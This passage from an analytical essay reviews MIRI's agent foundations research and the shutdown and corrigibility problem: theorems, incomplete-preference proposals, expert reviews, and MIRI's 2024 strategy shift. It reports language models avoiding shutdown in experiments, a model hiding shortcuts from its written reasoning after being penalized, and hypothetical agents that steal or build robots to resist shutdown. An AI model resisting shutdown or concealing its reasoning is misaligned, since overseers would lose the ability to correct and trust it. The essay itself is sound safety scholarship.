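By 2022 Yudkowsky had a much stronger view, writing that corrigibility is "anti-natural" to reasoning about consequences, because an agent can't bring the coffee if it is dead, and the same is true of almost any other goal. He compared training a corrigible AGI to getting a system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. He thought training might achieve this on familiar problems but expected it to fail on new ones.

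Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that MIRI's failure to find a formula "is not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable. A small calculation supports him. Suppose someone thinks a solution is as likely to exist as not, and gives a group of MIRI's size a 10% chance of finding one if it exists. If the group fails, that person's probability that no solution exists should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

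Christiano is right about the failed search, but Yudkowsky had a better argument than the search. In the toy case, each repair replaces one bad incentive with another, from blocking the shutdown button to forcing a press, and then to neglecting the button. This could happen because goal pursuit and corrigibility really conflict, or because the researchers kept trying variations on one kind of formula. We can't tell which from the published attempts.

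An impossibility theorem would help Yudkowsky most if it covered every agent capable enough to be useful and didn't rely on assumptions that developers could avoid. Christiano's side would gain most from a construction that meets a precise version of the five requirements. Because Yudkowsky's arithmetic comparison is about training, developers would also have to be able to train the construction into a system, and it would have to last as the system becomes more capable. Later researchers have produced partial versions of both the theorem and the construction.

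### Theorems about resisting shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved something close to an impossibility theorem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out its six assumptions. Most are standard conditions of rational choice, such as transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The least standard one is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

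The remaining option is an agent with no preference between the two outcomes. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) cites the 2015 result and a later theorem by Thornley as showing that such agents will be rare. If the agent values the two outcomes equally, the smallest improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley calls this a knife edge, and the shrinking range in the toy case is an example.

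Thorstad doubts that the theorem shows a danger of catastrophe, because it describes an agent before anyone has asked it to do anything. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it, but still drop it when its owner asks. Similarly, he argues, a request to shut down gives the agent evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent to tampering with the button after they have asked it to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to make an agent that always does what people want, but Thorstad replies that falling short of this is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

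This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a proof of danger, but it holds only if developers have already given the agent a reasonably accurate concern for what people want. Yudkowsky doubts that they can. The agent that drugs people to satisfy them is an example of developers trying to do this and getting it slightly wrong.

Experiments on language models leave the question open. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models of 2025 avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving the instruction priority over all others reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind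 then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. The models seem to have been trying to finish their assigned task under confusing instructions, which is a mild form of the coffee argument, and clearer instructions mostly stopped them from avoiding shutdown. None of these models could have done serious damage by carrying on.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley used the theorems to look for an assumption to drop, and chose completeness. An agent's preferences are complete if, whenever it has no preference between two options, a small improvement to either one would make the agent prefer it. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint. No set of scores can represent this, because pistachio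 would need the same score as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher score than plain mint.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between "lives" of the same length, measured as time until shutdown. Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agent never gives up value to shift probability from one length to another. In the toy case, suppose blocking the button reduces the chance of shutdown from 50% to 1%. An ordinary agent blocks the button because blocking averages 8.91 and leaving it alone averages 5.5. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length. Blocking leaves it with 0 instead of 1 if it shuts down early, and 9 instead of 10 if it continues. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone, and it would do so even if continued work were worth a million.

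The proposal works only if the agent has to give up something it values to resist shutdown, which Thornley thinks is almost always the case. The agent's preferences must also stay incomplete. Thornley lists Yudkowsky among the people who have argued that agents would want to complete their preferences, because a sequence of trades can exploit the gaps. For example, someone might swap mint ice cream with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, which they like less than what they started with. Thornley answers that an agent can refuse the last trade by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but an engineer only needs to know whether it is possible.

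Two of the old problems remain in some form. First, the agent will not give up 0.1 to keep the button working, because that would mean accepting a loss to shift probability between lengths. Thornley claims an advantage over Armstrong's method here, because the new agents do not act as if a shutdown signal will never come, so they can have a reason to preserve their ability to respond to one. Second, the agents can still manage the news. In a variation on the coin case, the agent builds a robot in advance that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the toss goes well. Thornley considers this unlikely to matter much in practice, since it works only where the agent can commit itself beforehand, and doing so uses resources.

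The agents are also reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly, with a 99% chance of staying in operation to earn another $100, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down before it can earn the $100. Honest work brings in about $100 on average and theft about $3. The agent still steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it not to steal. Only its lack of preference about how long it operates would have to be right on the first critical try.

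Thorstad thinks this approach may sacrifice too much, because an agent that chooses at random between running for a short time and running for a long time will keep doing so however much more it could achieve by running longer. Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise.

### Experiments on trained agents

Developers can train this lack of preference by reducing an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses to run for the same length of time before shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) tested this on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. The agents learned to vary how long they ran while still collecting coins effectively.

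*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and small language models. In one test question, a model must draft a mayor's speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, which would give the speech a score of 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, which would give it a 9. The model can spend effort to reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. This raises the average score from 6 to 6.5, but a model that is neutral about length should still decline to do it, because the speech is worse whether shutdown comes early or late.

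*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training on simpler questions, with no element of chance, roughly halved the average probability of interfering, from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B. The share of questions for which interfering was the most likely answer fell from more than half to almost none. These figures compare trained models with untrained ones, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning in general. Another version of the paper covers four language models and also compares them with models fine-tuned on a conventional reward. The share of answers that interfered was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in those conventionally trained models.

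This is encouraging for Christiano's side, because the behaviour carried over to a kind of question the training had not included. But the models were small by 2026 standards, and they only chose between options in a written story. Yudkowsky's prediction is about systems whose abilities reach far beyond their training, and an experiment of this size can't test it.

### Other ways out

Another approach keeps a complete ranking but gives safety strict priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single utility function with five parts, ranked from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a formal model of the off-switch problem, and extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents, where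 indifference fails. In the toy case, the agent would give up the 0.1 because no amount of work outranks access to the switch.

That comes closer than anything else here to the construction MIRI wanted. But the guarantee depends on developers specifying or training each part with only small errors, which Yudkowsky thinks they cannot do for a system much more capable than people. Strict priority also raises again the 2015 worry that an agent would check its off switch forever.

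*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) draws on both ideas. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which an AI tries to satisfy a person's preferences without fully knowing them. Utilities are "non-Archimedean" if no quantity of one good can make up for the loss of another, as in Nayebi's ranking. Thornley and Nayebi each gave up part of the standard theory of utility, which Soares and colleagues had suspected might be necessary.

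In 2024, MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the AI's only goal. This would remove the conflict over maintenance, because the agent would have no other work to save its 0.1 for. The AI would do useful work only because the people in charge wanted it done. But the goal is hard to define. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that they were not even close to formalising an agent that understands it might be flawed. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of corrigibility would have no other goal to restrain it.

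In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2024) instead defend the agent in the last row of the table. An AI whose final goal is its own shutdown will switch itself off if it escapes human control. Goldstein and Robinson argue that the danger of such an AI manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. Yudkowsky had excluded this solution by asking for an agent that was not trying to get shut down, so their proposal avoids MIRI's problem without solving it.

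### Is a well-described failure a result?

The mathematics in the 2015 paper is fairly simple. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* describes the paper's results as straightforward consequences of expected utility maximisation, and a reader can reproduce most of them with the numbers in the toy case. The 2015 paper is valuable for its list of requirements and its examples in which a plausible proposal fails. Other researchers have found both useful. Ten years later, Thornley tested a new proposal against the coin case and reported that it did not fully pass. Nayebi's guarantee covers agents that build other agents, a case in which indifference had failed. Thorstad doubts that the problem supports fears of catastrophe, but still begins by quoting the 2015 definition of corrigibility.

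By that standard the failure is a research result, though a modest one, and it belongs to the record of the agent foundations agenda, which included corrigibility. It shows why one particular way of combining two utility functions does not work, but not how hard the problem would be with a different approach. Yudkowsky's claim that corrigibility goes against the nature of capable agents is a conjecture he added later.

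## Did other researchers judge the foundational work the same way?

Outsiders assessed agent foundations well before MIRI's leaders stepped back from it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Carlsmith later wrote his report, was considering a grant to MIRI. Its staff organised their own peer review because they found the research hard to judge, since much of it fell outside any established academic field.

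### The 2016 review

MIRI chose five papers and results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. It favoured work by newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute. Christiano, Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, were technical advisers, and two of them reviewed each written paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers.

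The fifth item was logical induction, which is the best-known result in agent foundations. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the foundation's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after MIRI presented it in person, so the other reviewers judged agent foundations without it.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on software that reasons about its own proofs, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced. The reviewers disagreed about an unfinished draft by Kosoy. Summarizing its advisers' impressions, Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers thought the student would do substantially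 better with a supervisor.

The advisers also generally did not believe that solving the problems MIRI studied was crucial for making AI safe, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. It called the conclusion about potential particularly tentative.

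In 2016 the 20-year condition described one scenario among several. Ten years later, every leading AI company relies on deep learning, and most of the MIRI researchers in the 2023 poll expected AGI within a decade. Anyone who accepts the advisers' reasoning should now think the agenda is less relevant than it seemed in 2016.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had time for much more discussion. If that is right, the lukewarm reviews are not evidence either way about MIRI's progress. The prediction is convenient for MIRI, but MIRI made it before the reviews. The claim that reviewers needed more discussion is more plausible for the importance of the work than for its technical quality, because they did recognise an impressive paper.

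Soares (2016) nevertheless called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts responded. In a later forum discussion, MIRI explained that two of the papers showed simple approaches to logical uncertainty that had proved hard to reconcile, and that it had not chosen them for their difficulty. It said that learning to separate the two approaches had been a key step towards logical induction. A reviewer who read either paper alone could hardly have known this. MIRI also admitted that it should have explained its thinking earlier and more carefully.

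*2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity* (2017) called Open Philanthropy's verdict "somewhat equivocal" and objected to the personal ties Open Philanthropy had disclosed, including shared houses and relationships between coworkers. Such ties were more likely to soften Open Philanthropy's criticism than to sharpen it.

### What logical induction changed

Open Philanthropy's opinion improved the following year. An AI safety-minded machine-learning researcher, generally regarded in the field as outstanding, gave Open Philanthropy a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

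Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes the case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" as much more robust than before. The foundation was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It renewed and increased its grant sooner than it had expected to, partly because it had since funded other groups and was less worried about appearing to endorse MIRI. The larger grant therefore suggests a greater change in its view of the research than had taken place.

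### Dewey's 10%

Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the agenda for the 2016 review, and in 2017 he published his own assessment of "highly reliable agent design". This was MIRI's name for the central part of agent foundations. Dewey had often come away from conversations with MIRI without a crisp statement of why this mattered, so he reconstructed the case himself:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once they are capable enough.
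2. Builders who lack a satisfying description of good reasoning will probably make many mistakes in the design.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. Builders should therefore begin by working out the description.

Soares called this a decent summary but wanted to change the third step. He did not think an AGI's code had to be free of bugs, and he expected a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work. He worried about early choices that look small but make a system extremely hard to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. That decision still causes security holes.

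Dewey agreed that the existing theories of rational agents were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings they cannot describe. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of description would fit the first advanced systems. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect learning agent, had inspired two accomplished researchers but did not seem applicable to real systems. Engineers would have to approximate any such ideal, and the approximation might lose the properties that made it attractive. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined insights the field was already using, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were the better precedents.

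Dewey also saw the programme's low support among AI researchers as evidence against it. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia had put them off, because he thought something similar had happened in philosophy. He was fairly sure MIRI's decision theory was a very significant step forward, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. But AI researchers had shown much more interest in other topics MIRI proposed, including corrigibility, so they were not ignoring the institute altogether.

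Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for the other research. Some of MIRI's researchers were much more optimistic. Dewey considered them thoughtful, with a good record on AI risk, and thought it would be a mistake to give their views only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. A one-in-ten chance of helping to avert a catastrophe justifies a fair amount of work, and Dewey wanted enough of it to continue so that people could find out whether he was wrong. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

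He preferred research on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, so that a harmful decision could come only from a series of steps people had endorsed. He called his arguments for this approach loose, and wrote that he would be more optimistic about MIRI's theory if the approach had significant problems.

Google's accidental experiment in 2026 exposed one such problem. Penalizing a model's written reasoning is a crude way of disapproving of its steps, and the model responded by leaving shortcuts out of what it wrote. That should move someone with Dewey's views only slightly towards MIRI, because the theory would still have to apply to neural networks before it could help.

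His assessment isn't independent of the 2016 review. He said the advisers' opinion was probably the biggest single piece of evidence for his point about the lack of advocates, and much of his hope for the alternative came from Christiano's writing.

### Team, tools or target

In 2016, Christiano had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. By 2022 he had a low opinion of MIRI as a research group and doubted that it could make much progress even on most problems that established fields routinely solve. He also wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that Yudkowsky's statements about how research works did not seem to be based on the history of science, familiarity with well-functioning academic disciplines, or research experience.

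Christiano gave no example of a problem that would defeat MIRI, and nobody has run the comparison. The remark about an unsupervised graduate student supports his view, but he was one of the advisers behind it. He did acknowledge that alignment is unusually unforgiving. Researchers in other fields tend to choose problems that are just out of reach, whereas people chose alignment because it is important, and nobody has made sure that it can be solved.

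His criticism does little to support MIRI's leaders, because if the group would have struggled with ordinary problems too, its failure is weak evidence of how hard alignment is.

Kosoy, who shares much of the leaders' pessimism, blamed the methods. In her 2023 review of Christiano's essay, she accused him of treating formal proof as a model of reasoning in general, "the same mistake that plagues much of MIRI's research". In her view, people and other general reasoners run real or imagined experiments, build models that explain the results, and use the models to decide what to do. An agent that relies on proofs might take five dollars instead of ten because of a proof about its own behaviour, but a reasoner of the kind Kosoy describes may not have this problem. She still had faith in theoretical research, including her own agenda.

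Garrabrant had already given MIRI's side of this in a discussion at the end of 2021. He said MIRI studied agents that rely on proofs because it could say something precise about them, and never because it expected real AI to look like them. Its researchers, he said, cared about agency in general and would use any model that helped. He believed *Embedded Agency* had not mentioned AI before it was edited.

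This is a good reply to people who think MIRI expected AI to run on logic, but it doesn't fully answer Kosoy's objection. A researcher who studies a convenient model still has to show that the difficulties found there also arise outside it. The objection applies less to logical induction than to the older work, because logical induction replaced proof with probabilities that improve over time.

Garrabrant was talking to John Wentworth, who has a similar theoretical programme. Wentworth called MIRI the best organisation at this kind of research and said all the work he discussed was at least great. But he argued that, for most of its history, MIRI had concentrated on agents that reason about themselves instead of aiming directly at a general theory of agents. He asked whether each result would apply to the bacterium *E. coli*. He thought logical induction probably would, but that it would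 add little to what older theorems already show about the bacterium.

Wentworth concluded that MIRI's slow progress was not strong evidence that the subject is hard. He expected direct work to go fairly fast, and gave his plan a better than even chance of succeeding before AGI, which he thought was probably 10 to 15 years away. Much of that confidence came from other people's research, above all that of MIRI's agent foundations team. A few weeks earlier, MIRI had published the chat in which Yudkowsky called the situation incredibly grim.

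Garrabrant thought the two targets were closer than that. He suggested that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's own goal for half as long. He estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, which makes about 40 researcher-years, or 20 after halving.

A simple model shows how much this should matter. Suppose the theory takes an average of either 20 or 100 researcher-years, that both are equally likely at the start, and that each year brings the same chance of success. The probability of 20 researcher-years without success is e<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%, if the average is 20, and e<sup>−0.2</sup>, or 82%, if it is 100. After 20 such years, the chance that the average is 20 falls from 50% to 31%. If all 40 years counted, it would fall to 17%.

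Garrabrant said the update was not very large, and Wentworth agreed with his account. Both understood the research far better than most of the 2016 reviewers did, but their careers also depended on it.

### Verdicts from 2025 and 2026

Ngo (2026) gives the most favourable recent judgment in *What just happened*, the first part of a history of the alignment field. He argues that the field has largely stopped trying to understand intelligence scientifically and has settled for improving existing systems. He thinks agent foundations is the only branch that consistently aims at deep scientific progress, and so the only one that is reliably good to promote.

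Ngo mainly praises the aim of the research. He also finds very deep insights in the work on decision theory and in a result about programs that cooperate after proving things about one another, but concedes that nobody has yet built on them in ways that make their depth obvious.

One of the first to disagree was a commenter who had helped create the subject. The paper on cooperating programs credits them with its main result. They see little connection between agent foundations and the AI that companies are now developing. They called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and said they were wary of overselling it. Another reader had the impression that not much had come of agent foundations.

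A third reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory as simple as those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He granted that some fields stay messy and that it is hard to tell in advance which will. His answer is a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the attempts so far have made progress.

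Several readers doubted that theory can come before practice. One pointed out that steam engines existed for more than a century before thermodynamics. Another corrected this history, noting that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. But Black was an experimenter, so the example supports the view that theory should develop alongside working machines. In a separate discussion, a critic of agent foundations asked how its researchers could know without experiments that their mathematics described anything real. The researcher defending the field replied that experiments would only be a formality.

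The judgment also depends on what counts as agent foundations, and the record looks better if it includes everyone who studies agents mathematically rather than only MIRI. A reader who thought Christiano's and Amodei's expectations had been "resoundingly vindicated" listed several promising lines of safety research, including a theory of games with many agents and an account of agents in terms of cause and effect. Ngo replied that both count as agent foundations. Elsewhere, a forum user accepted the leaders' opinion that the work MIRI used to fund would yield few useful results, but refused to extend it to all agent foundations research.

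In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025), Wei Dai, an early cryptocurrency pioneer who says he had argued against MIRI's plans since 2004, instead criticises what he describes as MIRI's plan around 2013, to build a world-altering friendly AI. Other participants disputed that description. One, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembered a plan to make technical progress and attract other people to the problem. But in a video that was online by 2011, Yudkowsky had said that someone had to build a friendly AI and added, "'Someone' is us."

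Dai argues that the plan would have been bad even if alignment turned out to be technically easy. A small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden problem, so switching the system on would be reckless, and a cautious team would never do it, which would make the plan pointless. He would have been more comfortable with something like cryptography, where many experts attack a proposal for years before anyone relies on it.

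One commenter objected that every other project would have the same faults, so listing them proves nothing until somebody compares the plan with an alternative. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and increase human intelligence first. Yudkowsky now recommends something similar because the technical problem looked too hard, whereas Dai would have rejected the plan however good the theorems were. Ngo judged the strategy less harshly. When Dai raised the matter in reply to Ngo's retrospective, Ngo answered that the plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand agents before building anything.

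### One low opinion, several remedies

These judges want different things to change.

| Judge | Main fault | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders | Pace | More time, and people with greater intelligence |
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Relevance to deep learning; low output | Research closer to machine learning |
| Dewey, 2017 | Relevance to the first advanced systems | Training AI to reason in ways people approve |
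| Wentworth, 2021 | Direction | Aiming directly at a general theory of agents |
| Christiano, 2022 | Team | Far more effort, from stronger research groups |
| Kosoy, 2023 | Methods | Theory that does not rest on formal proof |
| Dai, 2025 | Strategy | Delaying AI |
| Ngo, 2026 | Too few people build on it | More agent foundations |

MIRI's leaders and Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed most closely on timing, since both thought the theory was unlikely to help if AGI arrived soon. The advisers concluded that researchers should work more closely with machine learning, but Yudkowsky thought that most such work would predictably be useless for a superintelligent system.

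Some of these criticisms weaken others, so they can't simply be added together. If Christiano is right about the team, or Wentworth is right about the target, then a decade of slow progress is weak evidence of how hard the problem is, and a different group might do much better. If the leaders are right that the problem is too hard, a stronger team or a better target would have made less difference than either critic supposes. Dewey's doubt would apply in either case, because a completed theory might still not describe the AI people have built.

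## What did MIRI do about its foundational research afterwards?

MIRI's spending and staffing after December 2020 are a check on what its leaders said. If they had thought agent foundations worthless, MIRI would presumably have stopped funding it. MIRI kept funding it for another three and a half years, then parted with the team that did the work.

### Support without growth

In 2021 and 2022, MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size, without trying to expand it, and gave some support to the people still working on the 2017 programme. Soares and Yudkowsky no longer worked mainly on research, and MIRI focused on looking for better plans, debating with other researchers and publishing its background views. Its yearly spending fell by about 30%, from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, according to figures MIRI gave later. Since the agent foundations team did not shrink,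 most of the savings presumably came from the 2017 programme.

Some time after the June 2022 list, a staff member explained in a forum comment how MIRI chose what to support. MIRI had no overall plan for solving alignment. If an idea offered even slight hope and lacked money, MIRI made sure somebody funded it, at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea offered significant hope, MIRI would put everything it had into it, as it had done with the 2017 programme. No idea met the higher standard, but several met the lower one, evidently including agent foundations, since MIRI was still paying for it.

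MIRI also supported the rest of the field more than Yudkowsky's remarks would suggest. It helped set up a shared workspace for other safety organisations, including Redwood Research, and often advised researchers and engineers who did not fit MIRI's unusual jobs to apply to Redwood.

### The January 2024 update

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, and Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, published the new one in January 2024. MIRI now aimed to secure an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people, to explain the danger to a broad audience, and to pursue a portfolio of research, including technical work on alignment. Bourgon expected the research to rank below the other two aims. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later.

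Bourgon wrote that little progress had been made relative to what the problem requires, "including at MIRI". This judgment covers the theory as well as the 2017 programme. But Bourgon was comparing the results with the size of the task, so someone could think highly of logical induction and still agree.

MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments would act. Either reason could have been enough by itself. Suppose, for example, that MIRI estimates the chance, in thousandths, that its work will prevent a catastrophe if it concentrates on research, and the same chance if it concentrates on politics.

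| What changes | Research | Politics | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | Research |
| Less hope of a technical solution | 0.5 | 1 | Politics |
| More hope of political action | 2 | 4 | Politics |
| Both | 0.5 | 4 | Politics |

In the third row, MIRI changes course without lowering its opinion of its research. MIRI's account matches the fourth row, but MIRI did not say how much each estimate had changed.

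Much of the evidence MIRI cited was political. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. The technical evidence was that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some people at MIRI more than they expected. They now thought it more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. This was a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it had no bearing on whether any theorem about agents was useful. MIRI was also pessimistic about its new plan, calling political efforts "very unlikely to save us" but better than the other plans it knew of.

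Some readers doubted the first reason. One, who had argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, thought MIRI had once been too confident that it could solve alignment quickly and was now probably too confident that alignment was extremely hard. This reader still wanted a pause, because they put the chance of doom from misalignment at about one half. So a pause could be a good idea even if the theoretical work was going reasonably well.

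### Thiergart's dissent

Bourgon included his colleague Lisa Thiergart's disagreement in a footnote. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought its strength in the medium to long term was research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people to run experiments.

Thiergart wanted MIRI to shift to research that would help regulators, such as work on safety standards and on how to measure whether a system meets them. She suggested MIRI draw on its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks for this. Because she did not expect much regulatory success in the next one to three years, she also thought MIRI should aim its arguments at government scientists, regulators and decision makers in AI companies, and support those arguments with technical evidence where possible.

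MIRI partly followed Thiergart's proposal for research in support of regulation. In 2024 it launched a programme on technical AI governance, which studies questions such as how an international agreement could monitor the computing power used for AI, but it did not keep its theorists to help with this work.

### Who should solve alignment

MIRI wrote that it had become more pessimistic about alignment research unless political action gave researchers more time. If lack of time were the only problem, a successful halt to AI development would make the theory worth pursuing again. But Soares and Yudkowsky wanted to leave alignment to people with enhanced intelligence. One method of enhancement they had in mind was uploading, or running a copy of a human mind on a computer.

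Soares also thought enhancement had a practical advantage for governments. Officials might struggle to tell when humanity understood AI well enough to resume building it. Enhancement seemed to him far less risky, and its success easier to recognise.

Several readers objected that enhancement would take too long. One thought repeated embryo selection could achieve it over decades to generations. Another replied that geneticists already knew enough variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points. But in 2023, the median date by which MIRI's researchers expected AGI was 2032, when a child born in 2025 will be seven. The proposal works only if a halt comes first and lasts for decades. Others worried about uploading because whoever owns the server would have absolute power over the uploaded person.

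Readers asked why MIRI did not invest in enhancement if its leaders thought it so important. A participant replied that MIRI was more likely to encourage others to do it. None of MIRI's three objectives was to fund such work, so for a while it still spent more on the theorists than on the people its leaders hoped would replace them. This spending did not closely match its leaders' opinion of what mattered most, but the two weren't necessarily inconsistent, because MIRI had no particular skill in biology.

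### The team leaves

In January Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. In April MIRI (2024) was still supporting technical programmes, though public communication and policy change were now its top priority. In its June newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers.

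MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and "sponsored" the team. As AI advanced, they had grown more pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time, and had turned to other priorities. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and called it a real attempt at one of humanity's most important challenges. Organisations usually praise departing staff, so the praise is weak evidence of how MIRI judged the work, but the reason MIRI gave is the one its leaders had been giving for years.

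Lack of money does not explain the decision. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. Its senior leaders had considered giving the team a different focus. They had also considered fiscal sponsorship, in which a charity handles legal and financial administration for an independent group. If such a group had raised its own donations, it might have cost MIRI little. MIRI said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

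One reader of MIRI's newsletter suggested that the split could let MIRI take more controversial positions in public without tying the theorists to them, and that the theorists might find it easier to raise money from groups that wanted nothing to do with the advocacy. If this was the reason for the split, it had nothing to do with the quality of the research.

Bensinger had said in 2022 that MIRI's researchers did not need Soares's or Yudkowsky's approval to choose a direction. That may have been true of their daily work, but the team's place at MIRI turned out to depend on the two men's support. Closing the team shows that they ranked the theory below other uses of MIRI's attention once they expected to have little time. It doesn't show whether the theory was on the right track, because they could have closed the team for the reason MIRI gave whether or not they still believed in the theory.

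### What the theorists did next

A little over a month later, Demski, a member of the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He said the process leading to the decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI was therefore probably already discussing the change when it wrote in April that it was still supporting technical research.

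Demski was looking for grants and had opened an account for small donations. Several people, some of them former colleagues at MIRI, had told him that he would do better to continue his existing research than to switch to something else. His main project was an old problem from the agenda, the question of when an agent can trust its successors to keep the properties that make it safe. He hoped the same mathematics would show when people can justifiably trust an AI.

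Demski also complained about secrecy. He said people at MIRI had always had the idea that if the researchers came up with something good enough, something would happen, but he never knew what. He thought secrecy slows research significantly because nobody outside can respond to it, though he noted that some people at MIRI disagreed. Soares had argued in 2018 that privacy helped researchers think freely. If Demski is right, some of the slowness that disappointed MIRI's leaders resulted from their own policy. This would apply most strongly to the 2017 programme, since much of agent foundations was public.

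In 2026 Demski and Garrabrant joined Sam Eisenstat, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni in a new team at Resolution, a nonprofit. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they will continue the research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Their first projects concern how minds form concepts, when trust is legitimate, and how to give game theory better foundations. He argues that most engineers can reason precisely about situations they have never seen, and that people who build AI cannot yet do this.

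Gillen agrees with MIRI's leaders about much of the strategy. He thinks this work, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally puts a higher priority on delaying or stopping the race to build it. But he still sees value in working gradually towards the knowledge that alignment will need.

The new team may get help from automation, which MIRI's team did not have in 2020. Researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group, started Resolution to combine theory with experiments and to automate as much of the research as possible. Gillen is unsure how much the automation will help his team, and worries that such work could also speed up AI development in general.

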